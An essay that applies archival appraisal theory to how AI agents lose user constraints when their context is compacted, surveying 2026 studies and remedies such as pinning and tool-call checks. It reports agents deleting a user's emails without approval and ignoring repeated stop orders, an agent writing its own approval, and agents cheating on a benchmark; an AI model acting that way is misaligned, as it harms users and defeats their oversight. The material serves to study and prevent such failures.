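# What an AI agent must never forget: applying archival appraisal to an agent's constraints

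## Why archivists and AI agents both have to choose what to keep

Archival appraisal means deciding which records to keep and for how long. Archivists have argued for about a century over how to do it, because governments and companies produce far more documents than any archive can hold. AI agents now have a similar problem. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, largely on its own. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the agent must shorten or drop what it read earlier, sometimes including the user's rules.

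The best-known case dates from February 2026, when Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent released the previous November. It runs on the user's own computer, and Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as acting without waiting for a prompt. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, and Yue had come to trust it. She then tried it on her real inbox. She wrote on X, in a post reproduced by Willison (2026), that she had told it to look through this inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails without waiting for her approval.

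A screenshot Yue posted shows that at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one with a comment about trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts it at hundreds of emails. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes a speaker at that gathering who believed the whole inbox was gone.

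Yue called it a "rookie mistake". She said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and her instruction was lost in the process. That is her own diagnosis, but it's plausible. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-enacted the case a hundred times in *Lost in Context Compaction*, their agent deleted mail without approval in 30 sessions after compaction and in none before it. But Yue's explanation covers only how the deletions began. The three orders to stop were new messages that had presumably not been summarized, and the agent carried on anyway.

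### What happens in a compaction

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines context as the tokens that go into a model when it produces a response. The context window is the maximum number of these tokens. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) puts the context windows of leading models at 100,000 to a million tokens, or roughly 150 to 2,500 pages of dense text. Everything an agent reads counts towards this limit, including every file it opens and every batch of email it lists.

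The harness, the software that runs the model's tools and manages its context, has to rebuild that context for each request. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) describes this cycle in Pi, Earendil's programming agent. The first request contains a system message (standing instructions that come before everything else), some files, descriptions of the available tools and the user's message. The model replies with a tool call, such as a command to list twenty emails. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model has finished its answer, and then the user writes again. Each round makes the conversation longer, and once it exceeds the context window, the next request fails.

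Compaction replaces the earlier part of the context with a shorter version, usually a summary. In Pi it goes like this:

1. The harness notices that the conversation is close to the limit. Pi normally checks at the end of a turn. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, sets the default trigger in its testing tool Inspect at 90% of the window.
2. The harness picks a cut point. Everything after it stays word for word. Pi's default is to keep the latest 20,000 tokens, which comes to between 5 and 20 turns.
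3. Everything before the cut goes to a summariser, the model that writes the shorter version. This is a separate request with its own system message, and the summariser need not be the model that is doing the task. The prompt asks for a structured summary, with sections that include the goal, the progress so far and the key decisions.
4. The summary takes the place of the older turns. The next request holds the system message, the tools, the summary, the recent turns and whatever the user has just written.
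5. Work resumes. If a sentence from the older turns didn't make it into the summary, it is no longer part of what the model receives.

Yue gave her instruction before the agent had read any of the large inbox. If OpenClaw's compaction worked roughly as Pi's does, thousands of tokens of email pushed her instruction past the cutoff for messages kept verbatim, and the agent then retained it only if the summary included it.

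The summariser has to discard most of its input. Cim and colleagues put the reduction at 90 to 99% of the tokens. As the input rose from about 2,000 tokens to about 98,000, the average summary grew only from 981 tokens to 3,015, so its share of the original fell from nearly half to about 3%. Asking for a "very detailed" summary instead of a concise one made almost no difference. When they gave a model the same conversation and prompt ten times, the summaries varied in length and content, more so for long inputs. They tested four open-weight models on question answering and long dialogues, and the strongest current models may well do better. Still, because summaries can vary between runs, a rule surviving one test is weak evidence that it will survive next time.

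### Where a rule can live

A rule can sit in four places, and compaction treats them very differently.

Some rules are in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, and compaction doesn't change them. But users can't add rules to the weights in the middle of a task, and training instils general tendencies. Training may make a model careful with other people's property, but it won't include the rule that a particular inbox is off limits until its owner says otherwise.

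The system message is the next safest place for a rule. In Pi, the harness resends it with every request and the summary replaces only conversation turns, so the rule's wording stays unchanged. However, the rule takes up room in every request, even when it isn't relevant to the current task.

Most users put their rules in the conversation because that is where they type. Tom's Hardware reported that Yue did the same. Of the four places to put rules, the conversation is the only one that compaction rewrites.

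The last place is outside the context, in files or a memory store that the agent can read. How safe a rule is there depends on whether it is loaded automatically or the agent has to open it. Pi includes certain instruction files in each request, and a rule in one of those is about as safe as one in the system message. A note that the agent has to open survives compaction, but it helps only if something prompts the agent to look. OpenClaw also keeps instructions in files. Windows Central reported that Yue had already deleted lines telling the agent to "be proactive". After the incident, when the mail was already gone, the agent told her it would add her rule as a permanent one, according to Tom's Hardware, which would put the rule in a safer place. Inspect can warn a model before compaction so that it saves things to memory first, though the model must then judge what is worth saving.

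### Constraints, goals, preferences and facts

A constraint is an instruction that limits how an agent may do its task and stays in force until someone revokes it or its scope ends. Wang and colleagues define what they call side constraints in a similar way. An instruction passes their test if removing it would leave the goal of the task intact but make different behaviour acceptable. Yue's instruction to wait for her go-ahead passes, because the goal of suggesting what to archive or delete would have been the same without it. Her go-ahead would have lifted the constraint.

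Goals are easier to preserve in compaction than constraints. Nearly everything an agent does reflects its goal, so a summariser that misses the original request can usually reconstruct it from the work. But obeying a prohibition often leaves no trace, so a summariser that misses the prohibition may have nothing to reconstruct it from.

Facts are also more often recoverable than constraints, meaning that an agent can find them elsewhere after they leave its context. An agent that forgets that an inbox holds 4,000 unread messages can count them again. Constraints very often can't be recovered this way. Searching Yue's mailbox, for example, would not have revealed that she wanted to approve each step.

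Preferences are hard to classify. Wang and colleagues count them as side constraints, which makes sense for a study of what summaries leave out. But it is better to treat them separately when deciding what to keep in limited space, because an agent that forgets a preference for bullet points gives a slightly worse answer, while one that forgets a constraint does something the user had ruled out, possibly something nobody can undo. The wording of an instruction doesn't always show whether it is a preference or a constraint. "Keep it under 200 words" is a preference in a chat, but a constraint if the text has to fit a form that rejects anything longer.

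### Why archives throw most things away

In an archive, a record is a document that someone made or received in the course of an activity and kept, either as evidence of that activity or for the information in it. A letter to a ministry and the ministry's file copy of the reply are both records. Archivists usually group records produced by the same activity into a series, such as all the applications for one kind of licence, and appraise the series as a whole rather than each record separately.

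The idea that archivists should choose what to keep is fairly recent. The Dutch manual of 1898, a founding text of the profession, largely assumed that an archive would keep whatever it acquired. The volume of records made that unworkable. In a bulletin of the US National Archives, the archivist T. R. Schellenberg (1956) wrote that public records had been multiplying geometrically for several decades. He attributed the growth to rising populations, which needed more government, and to new technology for producing documents.

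He gave two reasons for cutting records down. The first was cost, since records need space and staff, and keeping all of them was "beyond the means of the most opulent nation". The second was that scholars could not find their way through so much material. He quoted a British pamphlet's fear that future historians might be "submerged in the flood of written evidences", and suggested that interest in a subject often falls as the number of records about it rises. On this view, free and unlimited storage would not solve the problem, because a collection has to shrink before anyone can use it.

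Schellenberg was writing about government paper and did not extend his argument to software, but both of his reasons apply there too. The context window is a storage limit, and each token in it adds to the cost of processing. On the second reason, Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends keeping the active context small because response quality drops as a conversation grows, and Cim and colleagues say that reasoning suffers well before the window is full. Context windows keep getting larger, which helps with the first problem but much less with the second.

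The archivist's habit of working by series also looks useful. Yue's session contained at least two series, a large one of email listings and a small one of short messages from Yue. Nearly all of the listings were recoverable, since the emails themselves were still in the mailbox until the agent removed them. An archivist would have appraised the two series separately and been far more careful with Yue's messages. A summariser that receives the whole conversation as a single text has to make that distinction itself while compressing everything into a few thousand tokens.

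The comparison has limits. Archivists usually appraise records after the business that produced them is over, and they can take time to study the office concerned. Compaction happens in the middle of an agent's work and takes seconds, and the agent may act on the result before any person has read it. Schellenberg also insisted that no technique could "reduce the work of deciding upon values to a mechanical operation". That makes his approach harder to apply to agents, since a harness needs either a mechanical procedure or a model whose judgement is good enough to replace the archivist's.

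Pinning would surely have been enough to preserve Yue's seven-word rule. The harness would have held the rule outside compaction and put it back word for word each time. But an agent that works for days collects corrections, permissions, exceptions and standing orders, perhaps from several people, and some of them will be out of date or contradict each other. Pinning them all would slowly rebuild the mass of text that compaction was meant to reduce. The agent therefore needs a memory budget, a fixed number of tokens reserved for what it carries through every compaction, and somebody has to decide which entries must survive every time and which ones the agent can do without.

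## How agents lose constraints, and what preserves them

An agent needs a memory budget because summaries don't reliably keep the rules it works under. In 2026 several research groups measured how often compaction loses a rule, which rules it loses first, and what a harness can do about it.

### How often a summary loses a rule

Wang and colleagues re-enacted Yue's case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave the agent a mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and an instruction like Yue's. Its delete command had no approval step. The harness compacted the context once, at 100,000 tokens, using Pi's prompt, and a scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or something similar. No message authorised a deletion.

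The 100 sessions came from 20 compactions, each continued with five different phrases. The rule was still in the summary in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted mail in two of them. It deleted mail in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule and deleted nothing in the other 47. Even when the scripted user repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of these, it wrote something resembling an approval itself and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete command, and deleted eight emails.

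The demonstration used only one mailbox and one model, so the same group also ran a broader test. They placed 15 constraints, such as "Don't write my phone number into any file, note, or form", in long histories of three kinds: agents using tools, an agent doing web research, and ordinary chat. Each constraint appeared once, in the user's first message, preceded by "For the rest of this session". About 100,000 tokens of other material followed, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini, which has a larger context window. After one compaction, a judge model, GPT-5.4, checked whether the summary still contained the constraint as an instruction. The table gives the share that survived.

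| Method of compaction | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
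| Keeping only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes single tokens | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Wang and colleagues report an average of 17%, which matches the plain mean of these 24 figures but is a poor guide to any particular system. The bottom two methods don't write a summary, and without them the mean is 23%. GPT-5.4-mini averages 50%, with results from 6.7% to 98%.

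The prompt clearly matters, but which prompt does better depends on the material. Pi's has a heading for constraints and preferences and Anthropic's doesn't, which may be why Pi's did better on tool use and research, though it did worse on chat. Most summarisers had the most trouble with the chats, probably because the researchers made each one by joining about 128 separate conversations, which left a single standing rule among some 257 user messages on changing subjects.

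Where and how the user states a rule also makes some difference. With gpt-oss-120b and Pi's prompt, summaries of the tool-use histories kept 36% of constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle of the history and 80% from the last message before compaction. Yue's instruction came early, close to the worst position for a rule. Putting "This is an important constraint" in front of a rule raised retention from 24% to 38%. Repeating a rule helped for about the first ten repetitions, and the gain had levelled off by 30. Retention was much higher in shorter histories, reaching about 90% on the tool-use material at 10,000 tokens.

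### What agents do once the rule is gone

A lost rule does harm only if the agent then breaks it. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested for such violations with nine tasks on seven models. In each task, the agent first receives a policy, such as never to email anyone outside the company. It then does a stretch of harmless work, and finally gets a request it can fulfil only by breaking the policy. A program can score the result without a judge model by reading the agent's final tool call. It records a violation if, for example, the recipient's address is outside the company's domain.

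The main experiment had 1,323 episodes, divided among seven conditions. With the policy in full view, no model broke it. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30%. Agents that had never received the policy took the prohibited action in 47% of episodes, so a single compaction removed nearly two thirds of the policy's effect. Violation rates after compaction ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 and 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 19%, Qwen3.6-27B at 30% and GPT-5.4-mini at 41%. Each model's rate is based on 27 episodes, so small differences between models mean little.

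For five of the models, Chen also checked whether the policy was still in the shortened context. The agents violated it in none of the 90 cases where it was still there and in 38% of the 315 cases where it was missing. These counts include runs in which an adversary tried to get the policy removed. Chen found that such attempts can succeed, sometimes even when the policy is pinned.

A summary that omits the policy may also be worse in other ways, which could explain a gap like this. To test this, Chen edited summaries for GLM-5.1. The model violated the policy in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when Chen put it back into the same summary. GLM-5.1 also obeyed the policy in an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, so the length of the conversation did not cause the violations.

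GLM-5.1 broke no policies in the main experiment because of its summaries. Chen had three models write summaries for one another on the five tasks with organisation-specific policies. The table shows how often the agent then broke the policy.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

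GLM broke the policy in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Chen concludes that violations follow the summariser and not the agent. That is slightly too strong, because the agent also matters. Given the same DeepSeek summaries, DeepSeek violated the policy almost three times as often as Claude. Each pairing of agent and summariser was also run only 15 times. Still, a more compliant agent only partly offset a poor summariser. Since many harnesses allow a separate model for compaction, an operator who switches to a cheaper summariser can make an agent more likely to break policy without changing the agent.

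Chen's compactions were deliberately harsh. When the limit on summaries fell from 300 words to 15, the share that kept the policy fell from 88% to 23%, and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%. Most harnesses allow longer summaries, but they also compress much longer histories, and they do so repeatedly. In Chen's tests of repeated compaction, the violation rate rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds. Each round starts from the previous summary, so a rule that is dropped once stays lost unless someone restates it.

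Ready-made software had the same problem. Chen ran 20 episodes with the summariser from LangMem, a memory library for agents, and DeepSeek broke the policy in 95% of them. GLM broke it in 70%, although its own summaries had protected it in the main experiment.

### Rules that exist in only one place

Five of Chen's nine tasks involve rules that vary between organisations, such as a spending limit of $100, a single approved region for deployments, or a requirement to write emails only in English. The other four involve general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations of the organisation's rules by 50 percentage points and violations of the safety norms by 6. Violations of the English-only rule rose most, by 67 points. Disclosing personal data and switching off security controls did not become more frequent.

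These figures measure violations, so they don't show that summarisers preserve safety norms better than other constraints. A summary may well have dropped the sentence about social security numbers, but a model trained to protect personal data will usually refuse the request anyway. That training won't make it follow one company's $100 limit if the summary leaves the limit out.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable split among instructions about the work itself. One part of the study used ProgramBench, a test in which an agent gets an executable program and its documentation and has to write source code that behaves the same way. The task prompt contains three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not go online and must write an original implementation. The researchers ran each model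 in OpenCode, an open-source programming agent, and counted how many of these rules were missing from each summary.

GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. The models omitted these rules even though OpenCode's prompt contains an explicit request for constraints that should persist. Averaged over the models, the number of missing rules rose from 0.92 in the first summary to 1.93 in the tenth and 2.65 in the thirtieth.

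The scores showed none of this. Results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on three long benchmarks hardly changed whether the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. After each compaction, the agent could reread its progress from files on disk, but the anti-cheating rules were only in the conversation. The title uses the term "compaction-friendly" because a benchmark that scores the finished product credits the agent for everything it can recover and doesn't penalize it for losing the rules.

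The researchers also studied 44 real sessions in which people worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Each session had at least one compaction, and the researchers used a model to extract 269 constraints that still applied when it happened. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost only 6.2% of requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of process instructions, which concern how the agent should go about the work, and 36.8% of exclusions, which put something off limits. The researchers count pausing for review between phases as a process instruction, so Yue's request to wait for her go-ahead would probably have fallen into that group.

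An agent can often recover a forgotten feature from half-finished code or a saved plan, but nothing in a payment module shows that the user put it off limits. A constraint is most at risk of being lost when it is recorded only in the conversation. Safety norms are also in the model's weights, and product requirements are often in the files, but an exclusion or a request to wait is usually in neither.

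Wang and colleagues sorted their constraints differently and found a similar pattern. Instructions about process survived least often, while preferences, such as metric units over imperial ones, tended to survive best. An agent with limited memory should prioritize them in roughly the reverse order. Even preferences survived only 36% of the time with gpt-oss-120b and Pi's prompt.

### Why one study finds 17% kept and another 81%

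The two averages look contradictory partly because they cover different instructions. All 15 constraints in the 17% figure concern how the assistant should behave. More than a third of the 269 constraints in the 81% figure are requirements for the product, which a summary has to include anyway for the work to continue. Without those requirements, the share kept falls to about 74%. For process instructions and exclusions alone, it is roughly 64%.

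The judges also applied different standards. Wang and colleagues told theirs to look for the constraint as a stated instruction and warned that "vague thematic similarity is not enough". For the real sessions, Salle and colleagues let their judge also accept a constraint that the summary clearly implied. The result still depended on which model applied this looser standard. Claude Sonnet 5 found 19% of the constraints missing and GPT-5.6 Sol found 24.5%.

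The position of the constraints probably contributed as well. Wang and colleagues stated each constraint once, at the very start, before a long stretch of unrelated text. People working on a real project give instructions throughout the session, and the agent may repeat them as it works. Still, the artificial setup doesn't seem to fully explain the 17%. Wang and colleagues also took 126 constraints from real GitHub issues, together with the records of agents that had worked on those issues, and no method kept more than 28.6%.

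The remaining difference is the summariser, which looks like the largest factor. On ProgramBench, with the same three rules and the same judge throughout, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 kept 83% of the rules and summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex kept 9%. That gap is larger than the gap between the two studies. Most of the summarisers behind the 17% are small open-weight models, and the 81% comes from a widely used commercial product. Neither figure is much of a guide to how many rules an agent with a different summariser, prompt or type of session would keep, so an operator would have to measure that on the agent itself.

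### Results on newer models

The studies that directly measured lost rules tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but not the strongest models available in December 2026. Newer summarisers may well be better. Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than the two GPT models on ProgramBench, although 43% of its summaries still omitted at least one of the three rules.

Most tests on more recent models don't measure the loss of constraints specifically. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) had models compress an agent's working context to a tenth of its size, then checked whether the agent could still finish the task correctly. Of the three best models, Kimi K3 scored 62.0%, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65.5% and Claude Opus 5 scored 68.5%. Compaction therefore still loses important information, even with much newer models, but the scores don't show how much of that information was constraints.

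*You don't need long context* (2026) reports more encouraging results. GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.5 mostly matched or improved on their ordinary benchmark scores when the harness kept their context very small and compacted often. These scores again measure task completion, which Salle and colleagues found can hold steady while the rules disappear. User reports suggest that the problem persists. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) collects complaints about programming agents after compaction, including that they stop following standing instructions and act on plans still awaiting approval.

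### Retention and compliance

Most of the figures so far measure either retention (whether a constraint is still in the context after compaction) or compliance (whether the agent obeys it). A good result on retention doesn't ensure a good result on compliance.

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for this. Besides compacted histories, they gave gpt-oss-120b complete histories of about 100,000 tokens, with the constraint intact in the first user message, and asked it to choose between a response that obeyed the constraint and one that broke it. The model chose correctly in 59% to 71% of cases, depending on the material. It picked the same response in 46% to 51% of cases when the history contained no constraint, so including the constraint made only a modest difference. When the researchers added the constraint after a summary, directly before the question, compliance rose to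 between 93% and nearly 100%.

In a smaller test, the model could write freely and use tools instead of choosing between two answers. It complied in 73.4% of cases with the full history and in 99.7% with a summary followed by the constraint. Although compaction loses rules, it can make an agent comply more often than the full history would if the rule is restated near the end.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) measures how well models follow rules as a conversation grows without compaction. The study has 4,416 trials on 12 models. Each trial is a simulated debugging session in which the model reads a policy file containing eight formatting rules at the second turn. Three rules require something, such as an incident number in every response, and five prohibit something, such as bullet points. On Mistral Large 3, compliance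 with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while the incident number appeared every time.

The data support a narrower claim than the title. Compliance fell steeply for only one rule. On the same model, compliance with the bans on the first person and on the word "however" stayed at 90% or higher throughout, though compliance with the ban on code blocks eventually fell to 53%. Gemma 4 31B followed nearly every rule. Models could also fail to meet requirements. In more than half of its responses, Qwen 3.5 left out a tag required at the end. Results for individual rules are available for only four of the models, and Gamage did not test whether a ban on revealing passwords would weaken as a ban on bullet points does. The study does establish that a prohibition can lose its effect while its full text is still in the context.

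Gamage attributes this mainly to the growing amount of text between the policy and the current turn, but allows for another explanation. If a model includes the incident number in every answer, each of its previous messages is an example of the rule, but avoiding bullet points leaves no such example. Summarisers have much the same difficulty with prohibitions.

Rules with real consequences can weaken in the same way. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this in newer models, using 103 scenarios involving email, files, money and similar matters. In each scenario, the user sets a task with a safety constraint, talks about other things for a while, and then asks the agent to resume the task. After about 6,000 tokens of other conversation, GPT-5.5 finished the task in breach of the constraint in 12.4% of runs, compared with 1.0% when the user restated the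 constraint on resuming. With a short history, the rate was 1.0% whether or not the user restated the constraint. Four other recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen-3.6, had rates between 8.9% and 9.7% in the long version without a restatement.

Six thousand tokens is a small part of any current context window, and everything was still in the agent's context. A stricter count included only cases where the agent had completed the matching task safely with the constraint in front of it. GPT-5.5 still failed in 11.5% of these cases, so inability to do the task safely explains very little of the result.

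Rates like these add up over a long deployment. Shen and colleagues show that if an agent with no violations so far has at least probability *ε* of breaking a rule at each opportunity, the probability of at least one violation in *n* opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*n*. With a risk of 1% each time, that comes to about 63% after 100 opportunities. The bound applies only if the risk never falls below *ε*, and a good safeguard might push it lower.

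*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) tests recall and compliance separately because a model can recall a constraint correctly and still not apply it. Asking an agent to repeat its instructions is therefore a weak check on whether it will follow them.

Chen found no violations wherever the policy survived, which looks surprisingly good compared with these other results. This is probably because Chen's compacted contexts were short and the forbidden request came right after them, so a surviving policy was always close to the decision it governed.

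The link between losing a rule and breaking it is also weaker in realistic work than in Chen's scenarios. Salle and colleagues looked at constraints that became relevant again after compaction in the real programming sessions. The agents violated 7 of the 24 constraints that the summaries had lost (29%) and 26 of the 137 that the summaries had kept (19%). On ProgramBench, agents also broke lost rules more often, at about twice the rate of kept ones. Both settings had so few violations that chance could explain the difference, and the researchers don't claim that losing the rules caused the violations.

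Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the summaries that kept the most rules, but it cheated in 12 of its ProgramBench runs on the two main tasks. In 10 of those runs, it broke a rule before the first compaction, so better memory would not have prevented the first violation.

### What preserves a rule

The simplest remedy is to change the summariser's prompt. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the summariser to preserve every constraint the user had set for the session. On the chat histories, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3-30B-A3B. That is a large gain for one sentence, but the summaries still omitted most of the constraints.

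Pinning works better because a constraint's survival no longer depends on the summariser. In Chen's main experiment, pinning a policy of about 47 tokens reduced violations to 0% on all seven models. It did not make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of similar but permitted requests, such as an email to a colleague inside the company, compared with 90% when the policy was simply part of an uncompacted context. Chen also pinned the relevant policy among 15 irrelevant ones and again saw no violations in 60 runs.

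At 47 tokens each, sixteen rules take up about 750 tokens, which is negligible for almost any agent. A hundred rules would take up 4,700, more than the average length of the long-conversation summaries that Cim and colleagues measured. Chen did not test that many rules, so it isn't clear whether agents would still follow them all.

A harness can also protect rules by where it puts them. When Chen put the same policy in the system message, compaction caused no additional violations. Violations rose by 50 points when the policy was a standing instruction from the user, and by 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory. A form of compaction that always keeps the oldest turn also led to no violations, because that turn contained the policy in these scenarios, but it would not protect a rule that a user adds later.

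All of this assumes that somebody has already picked out the rule. Chen's scenarios each contain one clearly worded policy, and the method can't handle a constraint that nobody has put into words. In an ordinary conversation the rules are mixed in with requests, corrections and small talk. The extractor that Wang and colleagues built is meant to find them there. It works in four steps:

1. After each message from the user, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads that message. It also receives the assistant's previous message, so that it can make sense of phrases like "do that going forward", and the list of constraints found so far.
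2. It decides whether the message contains an instruction that should persist. The test is whether the instruction would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. In doubtful cases it records nothing.
3. It rewrites each new constraint as a single sentence, notes the words it came from and adds it to the list, unless the same constraint is already there.
4. When compaction happens, the harness attaches the whole list to the end of the summary.

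With this in place, 93.7% of constraints were kept for tool use, 95.1% for research and 90.3% for chat. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%, close to the level reached when the researchers attached the correct constraint by hand. The extractor is fast because it reads only the user's messages. It took at most about 13 seconds for a chat of 100,000 tokens, and far less where the user had written only once.

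These results probably overstate the extractor's accuracy somewhat. The constraints in the test began with "For the rest of this session", which is the kind of signal the extractor looks for. Yue's instruction had no such opening and belonged to one particular task. A model asked whether that instruction would still apply after a few unrelated questions could reasonably answer either way, and the extractor does not record a rule when the answer is doubtful. The extractor also missed constraints on actions, which include instructions to wait for approval, more often than any other kind. It caught 88% of them on average and 83% in chat, compared with 97% of preferences.

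Attaching the list to the end of the summary helps with compliance as well as retention, at least at first, because it puts the rules close to the agent's next decision. As work continues, they get further away again. Gamage proposes restating prohibitions at fixed intervals, every seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and every ten for Mistral Large 3. Restating has limits, though. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted mail in 13 sessions after the user had just repeated the rule.

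Shen and colleagues go further and put a check between the agent and its tools. Their system stores each constraint as a rule, along with its scope and the kind of action that triggers it. When a new task arrives, a model selects the constraints that apply and adds them to the request. Before any risky action runs, a separate program checks it against those constraints. If a step such as a confirmation is missing, the program carries out that step first or blocks the action. On GPT-5.5, this reduced unsafe completions from 12.4% to zero, and safe completions rose from 76.3% to 94.0%.

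They tested the parts separately on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, which had an unsafe completion rate of 31.1% without protection. Adding the relevant constraints to the request reduced the rate to 4.3%, the check alone to 2.1%, and both together to 1.9%. A simple reminder barely helped, at 28.0%. For an instruction like Yue's, a check in front of the delete command seems safest, since it doesn't depend on the agent's attention when it acts. But the check can't enforce a constraint that the extraction step failed to store.

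A stored list can also contain false entries. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) compared summaries by two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, with an exact record of what each task allowed. On new tasks, 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 2.4% of gpt-oss-20b's contained a restriction that nobody had imposed. False approvals were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3%, but more dangerous. In one task, a person approved renaming a folder, then withdrew the approval two steps later. The summary mentioned the approval but not the withdrawal, and the agent renamed the folder in two of four runs.

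When Chu replaced such false approvals with neutral text, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. Agents that could see the full history took no unauthorised actions. False restrictions had a less certain effect on what agents did, and many were easy to prevent. The system message contained the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with one explaining that only the rules or the user's request can create such a requirement, and the share of summaries with a false restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%.

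Users can withdraw constraints as well as permissions, but the extractor's procedure has no step for removing a constraint. It only adds new ones and skips duplicates. If Yue had told such an agent to go ahead and delete the emails, her earlier instruction to wait would have stayed on the list, and the harness would have attached it to every later summary.

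## Evidential and informational value

Schellenberg's 1956 bulletin offers terms for thinning out such a list, and many archivists still use them. It sorts a record's value first by whom the record serves and then by what people can learn from it.

### Schellenberg's two distinctions

A record has primary value for the body that created it. An office that licenses pubs, for example, needs an application to decide on the licence, collect the fee and defend its decision if the applicant goes to court. Schellenberg counted administrative, fiscal, legal and operating uses as primary. A record has secondary value if it remains useful to others, such as other agencies or private researchers, long after the office has finished with it. Archives preserve records for their secondary value, which is the only kind the bulletin covers.

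There are two kinds of secondary value. A record has evidential value if it shows how the body that made it was organised and how it acted. It has informational value if it contains information about the people, things and events the body dealt with. The licensing office's instruction on which officials may refuse an application has evidential value. The applications have mostly informational value, because a local historian may want to know who kept a pub in 1931 without caring how the office worked.

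Schellenberg called a record's value "evidential" if the record bears on something important, namely the origin and main programmes of the agency. He did not mean that the record would stand up well as proof, or that it had stayed in unbroken custody, which mattered to the English archivist Sir Hilary Jenkinson. A genuine receipt for pencils therefore has almost no evidential value.

A record can have both evidential and informational value. Schellenberg separated the two only for purposes of discussion, and his own example of overlap was diplomacy and war, where historians want information about the government's actions themselves.

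### A minimum of evidence

Schellenberg (1956), in *Evidential Values*, argued that archivists should keep some evidence of how an agency worked even when they can't foresee any use for it. Officials need this evidence because the files hold precedents, help keep the government's actions consistent, and may help new administrators avoid repeating past mistakes. The public also has a claim to it, because the files contain the proof that an agency did its job faithfully.

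He also had a practical reason for starting with evidence. Hardly any archivist would deny that some record of every agency's organisation and functioning should survive, so they disagree only about how complete it should be. He expected judgements of research value to "differ widely". An archivist who starts with evidence therefore makes the safest decisions first and learns how the records came about, which helps in judging them for any other purpose.

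A British pamphlet that Schellenberg quotes describes the records a business needs as roughly those that would let someone else carry on the work "if the present staff or practitioner were wiped out". It says that much the same records show how the business was run, but allows a somewhat stricter selection for that purpose.

To find such records in a modern agency, Schellenberg's archivist works through three groups of questions:

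1. Who makes the decisions? Which units in the central office have primary responsibility for the agency's organisation, programmes, policies and procedures, and which only assist? Which field officers have discretion of their own? Which series reflect these decisions?
2. Which functions do the records relate to? Are these substantive functions, meaning the work the agency exists to do, or housekeeping such as travel and supplies? Which series show how each level of the agency performed each substantive function?
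3. How does the agency carry a function out? What supervision does it involve, and what transactions follow one another? Which records concern directing the work and which concern executing it? Which are duplicates, which summarise the transactions, and which few should the archivist keep as examples?

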